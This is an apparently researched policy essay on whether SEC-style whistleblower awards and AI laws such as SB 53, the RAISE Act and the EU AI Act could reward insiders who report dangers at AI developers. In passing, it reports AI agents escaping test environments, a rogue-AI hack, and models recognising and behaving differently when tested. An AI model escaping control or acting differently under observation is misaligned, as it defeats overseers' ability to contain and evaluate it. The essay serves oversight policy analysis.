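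In fiscal 2025 the SEC issued final denials to 275 people, nearly six for each person it paid. In Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026), Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office and now a lawyer for whistleblowers, interprets the denials as the clearing of a backlog. This is plausible, because applying takes little effort once the agency has posted a notice of a successful case, and some people apply for awards in cases they had nothing to do with. The SEC permanently barred five claimants that year for frivolous claims. Its staff recommended awards in 82 preliminary determinations that year, which fits with the larger number of awards in 2026.

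### Why awards divided by tips is not a success rate

The 48 people who received awards in fiscal 2025 amount to one for about every 560 of the 27,000 tips, or 0.18%. Without the 12,000 tips from the two repeat filers, the ratio is one for about every 310, or 0.32%. Neither ratio measures an insider's chance of an award, though both make it look very low.

The main problem with comparing a year's awards with the same year's tips is the delay between them. A tip usually takes years to lead to a case, and the case takes years more to lead to an award, so most of the people who won in 2025 had reported long before. The SEC received only about 6,900 tips in fiscal 2020. If all 48 winners had reported that year, about one tip in 140 would have led to an award. Because the number of tips has grown so fast, the same-year comparison will understate the odds even if the program has not changed.

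The two counts also measure different things. One person can send many tips, as the repeat filers did, and several people can share an award. The 48 recipients in 2025 were involved in only 31 enforcement actions. A good tip may also earn no award because it leads to a fine below $1 million, a case that the SEC brings mainly on other evidence, or a warning that stops the misconduct without a case. To calculate a real success rate, the SEC would have to follow each year's tips for perhaps ten years and publish the outcomes, which it has never done.

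The SEC sometimes pays whistleblowers in a later year than it grants their awards. In fiscal 2025, its fund paid them about $170 million, nearly three times what the agency awarded that year, because it was still paying earlier awards.

Whistleblowers classified 28% of the tips they sent the SEC in 2025 as market manipulation and 27% as offering fraud, or lying to people to sell them an investment. A disappointed investor can often suspect either from outside. Only 11% concerned companies' disclosures and accounts, where employees have a larger advantage over outsiders. However, two people sent 44% of all the tips, and the SEC does not say whether it excluded theirs from the percentages, so the breakdown may partly reflect those two people's complaints.

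### The CFTC's smaller and more uneven record

The CFTC made 73 awards worth more than $395 million in 56 matters between 2014 and the end of 2025. One person received nearly $200 million in October 2021, so the other 72 awards averaged about $2.7 million. The CFTC says the whistleblowers it has paid contributed to actions that produced over $3.3 billion in financial remedies, including about $160 million for victims.

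The agency also reports that about 42% of its enforcement actions in fiscal 2024 "involved whistleblowers", a large share that supports the view that tips have become part of its ordinary work. But a whistleblower can be involved by starting a case, by explaining documents in an open case, or by sending something that staff read and barely used. Only starting a case comes close to finding a violation that examiners would have missed.

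The CFTC made just two awards in fiscal 2025. Then, between July and September 2026, it awarded more than $150 million to ten whistleblowers, according to Newsroom America, which is more than a third of everything the program had awarded before then. By late September it had granted 15 awards worth over $158 million, according to Fuson's *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026). The SEC's total for fiscal 2026 was almost the same. In November the CFTC awarded over $11 million to 14 people who had exposed an extensive fraud, or about $800,000 each, according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). Awards rose because the agency decided more claims, some of them large, not because insiders suddenly became more useful.

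### Insiders and the cases nobody counted

About 60% of award recipients were insiders, according to the SEC's report for fiscal 2021. The rest included investors, competitors and analysts with no connection to the firm, so outsiders can also win awards if they are well placed to see misconduct or good at analyzing it. The report for fiscal 2025 does not give the insider share. The 60% figure covers only tips that led to awards, and insiders may well make up a smaller share of the thousands that did not.

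Nobody knows how many of the successful cases the agencies would have found anyway. The agencies choose which awards to describe, and naturally pick the impressive ones. In 2025 the SEC highlighted an award of about $12 million to a group whose leads widened both an investigation and the charges. Some of the group had suffered hardship for reporting. Such a case shows that tips can matter a great deal, but not how often they do or whether those people would have come forward without a chance of being paid.

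There is plenty of fraud left to find. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The paper compares former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. After Andersen collapsed in 2002, new auditors and suspicious investors scrutinized its former clients, whether or not they had done anything wrong. The estimate assumes that this scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud at those companies. If it missed some, the undetected share is larger.

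### Who finds fraud, and whether money matters

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), an earlier paper by the same three economists, traced who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Journalists, regulators of particular industries and investors betting against the company's shares also exposed many. The frauds became public between 1996 and 2004, before Dodd-Frank, so almost none of the employees could expect an SEC award.

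Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Much of health care's revenue comes from the government, so employees who expose false billing can sue under the False Claims Act for a share of the money recovered. Advocates of awards often cite the gap between industries, but the overall share of 17% implies that only about one case in nine came from health care, so the 41% describes a couple of dozen cases at most. Health care fraud may also be easier for employees to see, since a billing clerk can spot a false claim by comparing the invoice with the patient's file. The gap suggests that money encourages reporting but doesn't prove it.

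In the same study, 82% of employees whose names became public said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This is higher than the 57–67% who suffered retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample, although the two studies defined retaliation differently.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, provides better evidence about the effect of financial incentives. Federal appeals courts cover different parts of the country, and some of their rulings made False Claims Act suits more rewarding for whistleblowers in one region without changing the law elsewhere. Dey and colleagues compared what happened to whistleblowers' suits in the affected regions and in the others. Because the rulings did not depend on how much fraud there was in a region, the difference can reasonably be attributed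 to the incentives.

After the rulings, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. Those shares should have fallen if money had mainly attracted people with weak or invented accusations, so the finding is causal evidence that bigger rewards don't flood an agency with bad tips, at least under this law. A False Claims Act whistleblower has to file a lawsuit, usually with a lawyer who bears much of the cost, and that filters out many weak claims before an official reads them. By contrast, sending a tip to the SEC takes only one form, and one person can send thousands.

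In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied what insiders risk by reporting. They found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after their states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. This finding is also causal, and it supports the case for protecting insiders without paying them, since nobody paid these employees for their complaints. However, unemployment benefits replace only a small part of an AI engineer's salary, so the effect on such a person would be much weaker.

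### Larger penalties and fewer frauds

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Andrew Call and colleagues asked whether whistleblowers change what happens after an agency opens a case. They matched government records of employees' allegations with 658 enforcement actions over false financial statements, brought between 1978 and 2012. Cases with a whistleblower ended in larger fines for firms and their staff and longer prison sentences for executives, and the agencies started proceedings sooner. An early draft estimated the differences at about $93 million in penalties for a firm and 27 months in prison for an executive.

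These are correlations, and employees may be more willing to report large, flagrant frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway. Call and colleagues adjusted for many features of each case, but no adjustment can fully capture how blatant a fraud looked from inside. Most of the cases also came before the SEC's award program, so the study is evidence that insiders' information is valuable to investigators, but it does not show whether paying for that information produces more of it.

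Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022) found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at firms that the SEC program exposed to paid whistleblowers for the first time, relative to firms that were already exposed. The comparison firms had shareholders that were pension funds of states that, before 2010, already paid people for exposing fraud against the state. Those state programs could cover fraud at companies whose shares the pension funds owned, so Dodd-Frank changed less for these firms.

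This is the best available evidence about the SEC program itself, and its design supports a causal reading if the two groups of firms would have changed in the same way without the program. That assumption is open to doubt, because companies changed in many ways after the financial crisis and Dodd-Frank contained hundreds of other provisions. Of every 100 firms that would have committed fraud without the program, 78 to 88 would still have done so with it.

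Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Do the SEC Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting?* (2018). They looked for signs that managers had stretched the accounts to make profits look better, and found that such reporting declined after the program began. Stretching the accounts is often legal, so the decline is evidence of more cautious reporting more than of less crime. But their measure doesn't depend on anyone getting caught. In a study that counts only detected frauds, a program that catches more of them can make fraud look more common even while it deters some.

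The National Whistleblower Center's claim that health care cases deter fraud worth over six times what they recover comes from research by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2019), Leder-Luis tracked what Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, spent on the treatments at issue in several large whistleblower cases. After the cases, spending fell well below the level predicted from spending on similar treatments. The method can support a causal conclusion about those cases, but they were large and successful, so the average tip probably deters far less.

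In each of these studies, managers knew or could easily learn that they were breaking a rule, and somebody could measure the result in dollars. The findings therefore apply poorly to a danger that a firm's own experts disagree about.

### Whether awards empty the internal hotline

In 2010 the National Whistleblower Center told the SEC that 89.7% of employees who filed False Claims Act suits had first raised the matter inside their firm. This is the most quoted evidence against the argument, made by companies and Britain's regulators, that awards tempt employees to skip the compliance department. Among the insiders who won SEC awards in fiscal 2021, more than three quarters had reported internally or believed that their supervisors or compliance staff already knew.

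These figures rule out the worst fear, that most insiders would keep quiet at work and go straight to the government for money. They cannot show whether awards reduce internal reporting somewhat. Employees whose firms fix the problem after an internal report usually have no reason to sue or contact the SEC, so neither count includes them. We also don't know how many award winners would have told their managers if no award had existed. The SEC's figure overstates internal reporting, because it includes people who told nobody at the firm but thought their bosses knew.

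Internal reports seem to be valuable. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained nearly two million of them from more than 900 American public companies. Companies whose staff filed more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. This too is a correlation, and it may arise partly because well-run companies have both better hotlines and fewer scandals. But it contradicts the common belief among managers that many internal reports mean a company is in trouble.

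Nobody has yet shown that awards pull many reports away from such systems, though the loss could be serious if they did. In Iwasaki's model, moderate awards increase internal reports and very large ones reduce them. The model remains largely untested for very large awards, and an AI engineer's award might have to be that large.

### Fewer staff, smaller penalties and long waits

Most of the academic evidence describes agencies that were better staffed than they are now. The SEC lost 17% of its staff in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). That year it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). With fewer staff, that meant about 43% more reports per remaining employee. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement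 Division* says that the enforcement division has lost hundreds of people in two years and that the agency has restructured its regional offices. The division's director says this has not stopped him from building a nimble program.

A smaller staff can handle more tips if it sorts them better, and the 12,000 tips from two people may take little time to set aside. But the staff cuts make it harder to assign a difficult tip to someone who understands the subject. The Madoff complaints needed several hours from a person who knew options trading, and staff usually cut back on that kind of attention first when the queue gets longer.

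Enforcement has shrunk as well. The SEC brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* reports that the number of actions fell 22% in a year. The agency's leaders argue that case counts and dollar totals are poor measures of success, and they want staff to open cases that match their priorities.

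Because awards are a percentage of what the agency collects, that policy will affect whistleblowers a few years from now. If tips led to a quarter of the $1.1 billion and the SEC collected all of that quarter, awards would come to about $83 million even at the maximum of 30%, little more than half the 2026 total. An insider whose information falls outside the current priorities is also less likely to see it lead to a case.

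In 2021, when the award of nearly $200 million threatened to deplete the CFTC's fund, Congress had to let the agency put up to $10 million in a separate account so that the Whistleblower Office could keep paying its staff. The fund could run short again. The awards of July to September 2026 would cut it from its September 2025 balance of $213 million to roughly $60 million, before new deposits and other spending. That is low enough for the agency to be allowed to refill it from penalties, but large penalties arrive irregularly.

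Delay is the weakness that worries the CFTC most. The average wait of over two and a half years comes on top of the time taken by the investigation and the case. If an engineer sent in a tip in January 2027, the investigation and case took three years, and applying took a few more months, the award would come in late 2032. The agency concedes that such waits could discourage future whistleblowers. A 2019 Senate bill would generally have required it to decide each claim within a year, but did not pass.

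At the 5% discount rate used earlier, cutting the wait from two and a half years to one would raise the present value of an award by only about 8%. The wait probably matters more than that to someone who has lost a job and has to pay for housing. During a longer wait, the firm may also go bankrupt, or the agency may change its leadership or priorities. The CFTC's 30% presumption for smaller awards should help, partly by freeing staff time for large claims. In 2025 the CFTC also moved its Whistleblower Office to its general counsel's office, saying that judging claims is legal work.

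### The Justice Department's early payments

On October 20, the Justice Department (2026) announced a different way to address payment delays. Its Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program pays between $10,000 and $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. The department can pay at about the time it files the charges, without waiting for a conviction or to collect any money. A whistleblower who takes the early payment can still receive a larger reward if the case ends in a large financial penalty or forfeiture.

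The Justice Department's program covers only fraud in health care and in certain government benefits, with an emphasis on hospices, home health care, day care and special services. People who actively took part in the fraud cannot qualify, according to the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). Participants often have the best evidence, and the SEC and CFTC can pay them a reduced award.

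The program is a three-year pilot, and every payment is at the department's discretion. The Treasury has committed $25 million to it without specifying how much is for awards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Fraud-Tip Reward Claims Clash With Justice Department Rules* (2026). The full amount would cover about 830 payments at the top rate. President Trump described a more generous, uncapped payment of 1% of the money recovered, with no prosecution required. The published rules include no such payment and require criminal charges.

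A $30,000 payment is eight months' pay for a hospice clerk who earns $45,000 a year, and it may arrive while the clerk is looking for another job. For the engineer who earns $300,000, it is about five weeks' pay. It would cover a tenth of the $300,000 the engineer expected to lose by reporting, and it would be paid only if charges followed. Gneezy and Rustichini's results also give some reason to fear that payments this small will deter people who would have reported for nothing.

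The useful part of the design is that the department pays when it files charges. This removes two risks that a whistleblower cannot control, a long appeal and a defendant who cannot pay. It is too early to know whether this brings in tips that would not have come otherwise. The program may change companies' behavior first. In *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*, experts told Law360 that firms may now rush their internal investigations to reach the government before an employee does, and that the haste could backfire in some cases.

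## Whether AI law gives insiders a violation to report and a penalty to share

The Justice Department's pilot pays sooner than the SEC, but only if prosecutors charge someone with a crime. None of the American programs described so far pays for a warning about legal conduct. An SEC-style award for a tip about an AI developer therefore requires a rule that the developer has broken, an agency able to prove the violation, and a penalty large enough to share.

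### Duties that a court can enforce

California has the most important American rules in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

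Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and follow it. Normally every three months, they must send the emergency office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's civil penalties, and the penalty clause names only large developers, so smaller developers that breach their duties face no fine under that clause.

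Most of SB 53's requirements concern paperwork and honesty. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and no standard for test environments, but it requires a company to follow its own framework, which makes the company's promises enforceable. How much that helps an insider depends on the wording, since a promise of "appropriate precautions" is much harder to break than a promise of isolated tests. Bullock points out that a developer can comply with a framework that contains nothing meaningful, citing xAI's brief, general one as an example.

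This weakness comes from the law's design. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and requires officials to check what the companies disclose. The evidence this produces is meant to inform later rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with nearly the same transparency duties. It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial regulator (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could in theory demand fuller frameworks, though Bullock doubts that a New York financial agency can regulate Californian software companies as closely as the federal government could. Illinois, the third state with such a law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026),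 will require outside audits, but developers will hire and pay the auditors.

The EU's AI Act regulates danger more directly than California's law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An insider can therefore report a failure to reduce risk even if the company promised nothing. The European Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

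The United States has no federal equivalent. The draft Great American AI Act would create licensed auditors to judge developers' safeguards, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged the safeguards inadequate. A developer might be able to hire an auditor, hand over every record and ignore the auditor's advice without breaking the law. In that case, an insider who reported the developer might have no violation to cite.

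### What a share of the fines would be worth

None of these laws pays awards. Suppose legislators added the SEC's terms, with a share of 10% to 30% when sanctions exceed $1 million.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York will fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. The AI Act's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

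For Anthropic, the maximum EU fine would be far larger than SB 53's maximum for one violation. The company had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Its full-year turnover will be higher, so the maximum EU fine in 2027 would be at least $489 million. The SB 53 maximum equals about 16 minutes of that half-year's revenue.

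| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | 10–30% of it | Above the SEC's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000–300,000 | No |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000–300,000 | No |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $300,000–900,000 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, applied to Anthropic in 2027 | At least $489 million | At least $49–147 million | Yes |

A single SB 53 violation can never qualify for an award, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million and the penalty for each violation is capped at that amount, but several violations together could. The engineer in the earlier example, who expected to lose $300,000 by reporting and saw a 5% chance of success, would need a $6 million award to break even. At a 30% share, that requires $20 million in penalties, or 20 violations that each draw the maximum. If the attorney general's office were good enough to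 raise the chance of success to 50%, two maximum penalties would be enough.

New York's legislature first set the maximum fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat violation, but the amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A 30% share of the maximum fine for a repeat violation would have been $9 million under the original figures, compared with $900,000 after the amendment.

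The EU figure is a maximum, and actual fines may be far lower. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can then reduce or cancel it. But even one hundredth of the maximum for Anthropic would be $4.9 million, more than New York can impose for any single violation. Europe could therefore finance large awards, whereas California and New York would first have to raise their fines or find the money elsewhere.

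### The break-in that nobody had to report

Hugging Face found that the intruders in the July 2026 attack on it had reached five customer datasets. Supervisors would want an insider to report this kind of event, but California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold is a "critical safety incident", which the act limits to four kinds of event: a loss of control that kills or injures someone, theft or alteration of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

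An insider who told the attorney general that OpenAI was hiding the attack would therefore not have been reporting a breach of the incident rule. It might have been easier to show that OpenAI had breached its own framework.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also focuses on the allegedly deceptive safety claims. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times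 during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state got the larger number by investigating. It had served a subpoena in September, which the California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Someone who had worked on the tests could have told investigators which incidents mattered and which internal records described them.

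The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, each would owe $200,000 in penalties. If it instead counted a million misled customers, each would owe $2.5 billion. An insider would receive nothing in either case, because the unfair competition law has no award program. The SEC could not pay an award from the state's recovery either, because under its rules a state attorney general's case counts only if it is criminal.

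Private plaintiffs have even less to share. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other advocacy groups joined, seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but no penalties.

### Promises without a penalty

Federal policy relies mainly on promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, AI companies made four commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding." One was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

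An insider who reports a broken commitment of this kind can't claim an award, because no statute makes the breach unlawful and so no agency can collect a fine and pay the insider 30% of it. Koch and two co-authors write in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI fired three safety researchers two days after it signed the accord. One of them had been a contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Even if the firings went against the spirit of the accord, no regulator could penalize OpenAI on that ground.

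Voluntary commitments still have some value because companies can adopt them in weeks and may promise more than Congress would require. They also give insiders a public standard to compare with the company's conduct, which is useful if the company later lies about that conduct.

If a large developer falsely says that its auditor approved its handling of catastrophic risk, which laws apply depends on whom it told. The developer could owe up to $1 million under SB 53. If it deceived its customers, the Federal Trade Commission can sue, but the agency pays no whistleblower awards. If the customer was a federal agency, a whistleblower could sue under the False Claims Act for a share of the money recovered.

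In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity in federal contracts. Brian Markus, the former employee who brought the suit, received $2.61 million. An engineer who knew that a developer had misdescribed its test environment to win a federal contract could bring a similar case, but not if the misdescription appeared only in a blog post.

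### Deceiving investors

Securities law may offer AI insiders the most money, because it already has an award program and applies to private companies as well as listed ones. A share in a startup is a security, and a company that lies to sell shares may be committing securities fraud.

In 2018 the SEC charged the private blood-testing company Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about their technology. In 2025 it sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. According to the SEC, Saniger told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, although contract workers were completing them by hand.

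Securities fraud requires a false or misleading statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, made in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. The SEC's main antifraud rule also requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. Courts usually dismiss vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" as sales talk.

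Suppose a developer sells $5 billion of shares after telling investors that an independent auditor has confirmed that its test systems are isolated, when no auditor has looked at them. If the SEC fined the company $50 million and collected it, an insider's award would be between $5 million and $15 million. SB 53 might punish the same lie with a penalty of up to $1 million, but the insider would get none of it. The SEC's staff would also need little technical knowledge, because they would have to establish only that the audit never happened, not how an agent could escape.

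A serious fraud can still produce a small penalty. Elizabeth Holmes settled with the SEC for $500,000, half the amount needed for a whistleblower award, and gave up shares and control of Theranos.

In 2024, according to LawAI, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the SEC arguing that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke securities laws and the agency's own rules. Such a complaint need not prove that any model is dangerous. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million for agreements that impeded clients from reporting to the agency. A tip that led to a fine of that size could earn the whistleblower at least $1.8 million, six times the most that a share of one SB 53 penalty could pay.

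The SEC does not appear to have sued any frontier developer over its claims about safety. Its cases involving the developers' names have been more conventional. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026) reports that the SEC filed a complaint in September accusing a New York adviser of taking at least $1.27 million from funds tied to the two companies' shares. If the SEC collected only that amount, a whistleblower could receive between $127,000 and $381,000.

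### What a stock listing adds

Frontier developers are preparing to go public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic announced on October 26 that it had filed its registration statement (Form S-1) for a planned Nasdaq listing.

A company that sells shares to the public is liable to buyers for material misstatements in its registration statement, even if they cannot show that it meant to deceive them. Once listed, it must publish quarterly and annual reports certified by its top executives, which give insiders more statements to compare with what they know. Dodd-Frank does not protect staff who report suspected securities fraud only to their managers, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does once the company becomes subject to public reporting. Filing the registration statement (Form S-1) is not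 enough to start that protection.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains 93 pages of risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still plays down the danger quite a lot and mentions existential risk only briefly.

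Playing down a danger is not necessarily fraud, and a broad warning makes fraud harder to prove because investors were warned. But a company can't describe something as a possibility when it knows it has already happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for presenting the misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk for more than two years after learning of a real case. A listed developer would risk the same charge if it warned that its agents "could" escape from tests when its staff had already recorded dozens of escapes. A fine like Facebook's would allow a whistleblower award of $10 million to $30 million. The best evidence would be an internal incident log.

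However, securities law protects investors from deception and does not forbid dangerous systems. A developer could accurately tell investors that its next model might cause a catastrophe, then release it without breaching its disclosure duties. A danger mainly to third parties may also affect the company's value too little to be material. SB 53 has the opposite gap because it does not count a fall in share value as property damage.

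Relying on the SEC could also make developers less open. If every specific safety promise may become evidence of fraud, company lawyers will want vaguer promises, and insiders will have fewer statements to test. Disclosure duties limit how vague a listed company can be, but don't require it to promise any particular safeguard.

### Rewards for tips about chips

SEC-style awards are better suited to AI chip smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Beri and Baker suggest that paid tips could alert the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, to smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create an award program at the bureau and pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collects.

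Smuggling leaves invoices, serial numbers and shipping records that a freight clerk or data center technician can recognize without knowing how to train a model. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $50 million shipment could bring a $100 million fine and a whistleblower award of $10 million to $30 million. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of export controls.

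Collecting fines from smugglers is harder than collecting them from Seagate. Many smugglers use foreign shell companies that can disappear before they pay, which would leave the whistleblower with no reward. A tipster in China might also face prison, which a reward would not prevent, and the special visas that Beri and Baker propose would help only people who can leave. Export rules also change with American trade policy, so a tip about a banned shipment can matter less if Washington later allows the same chips to be sold. A program limited to chips also would not help an engineer worried about a test environment in San Francisco.

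The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI, which would let that engineer's colleagues report violations of a ban on the technology itself. Awards could help enforce such a ban, because a secret project needs many skilled people and any of them could expose it. But a percentage of fines would be a poor way to set the award, because the most useful tip would come before the forbidden system existed, when officials might stop the work and collect little or nothing. Officials would also have to decide whether an unfinished model was on its way to superintelligence, a question on which the firm's own experts might disagree.

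### Awards from a fixed fund

A government could instead set aside money to pay for valuable warnings, whether or not anyone owes a fine. The United States has a precedent for this kind of danger in a 1955 law, which offers up to $500,000 for original information that leads the government to an atomic weapon or nuclear material illegally made in the country or brought into it. The reward does not depend on a penalty, because finding a hidden weapon is valuable even if the government cannot collect a fine.

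An AI whistleblower fund could pay an engineer whose report leads a developer to repair a dangerous test environment before anything escapes. It could pay within months, without waiting for a court case and a penalty to be collected, and the amounts would be more predictable. An engineer with $300,000 to lose and a 50% chance of success needs an award of $600,000 to break even, and a $30 million fund could pay 50 such awards. If the chance were 5%, the award would have to be $6 million, and the fund could pay only five.

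The money for rewards could come from taxpayers or from a levy on developers. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million. Neither source would give the agency a reason to prefer cases with large fines over warnings that prevent harm. But legislators can cut an appropriation when budgets are tight, and a fund with a low cap might offer payments too small to matter to people with millions of dollars in equity.

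Fixed awards are also easier to abuse. When an award is a share of a fine, the firm loses more than the whistleblower gains. Without a fine, an engineer could plant a flaw, have a friend report it and split the award. The agency could refuse to pay anyone who helped create the danger, but it would first have to find out who that was.

Judging the warnings would be harder still. The SEC pays an award after it has established a violation, usually through a settlement or a court judgment. If a fund paid for tips about conduct that was dangerous but legal, officials would have to decide for themselves whether the danger was real and whether the tip had reduced it. They could require a test that demonstrated the flaw, or proof that the developer changed its system because of the report. Officials can check a tip under the 1955 law by finding the weapon, but to check a warning about a model's future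 behavior, they would need access to the model and people who know how to test it.

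## Whether AI developers' staff would know of a danger and report it

A fund that rewards warnings could pay out only if someone inside a developer knew of a danger and was willing to tell officials about it. Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to know, because the people who helped build a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks. This is clearly right for some risks, but there are others that even the people who built the model don't know about.

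### What staff know and what nobody knows

Much of what an official would want to learn is known to at least one team. If a manager cancels a safety test, the engineer who was going to run it knows. Security staff know which weaknesses they haven't fixed, and the people who dealt with an incident know it happened, whatever the company has told the public.

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose routine evaluation finds that its new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks if a user makes some effort to get around its safeguards. The evaluators think the attacks could do tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company is under pressure to match its rivals, so it adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. An evaluator there could report the result and point to the public statement that contradicts it, and an official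 would only have to compare the two documents.

Staff may not know how a model will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Engineers train a model instead of writing a rule for each situation, so they can't look up its future behavior in the code. Tests cover a small part of what users will ask for, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026) in a *Scoop* interview that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

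| Fact | Who knows it | What a report could do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers skipped a promised test | The team that would have run it | Lead officials to the test plan and the missing result |
| The company hid an incident | The staff who responded to it | Give officials a date and the name of a log |
| A public summary misstates a result | The evaluators | Give officials two documents to compare |
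| Outsiders could copy the model | Security engineers | Prompt an inspection and a repair |
| What the model will do in untested conditions | Possibly nobody | Reveal that the company has not checked |

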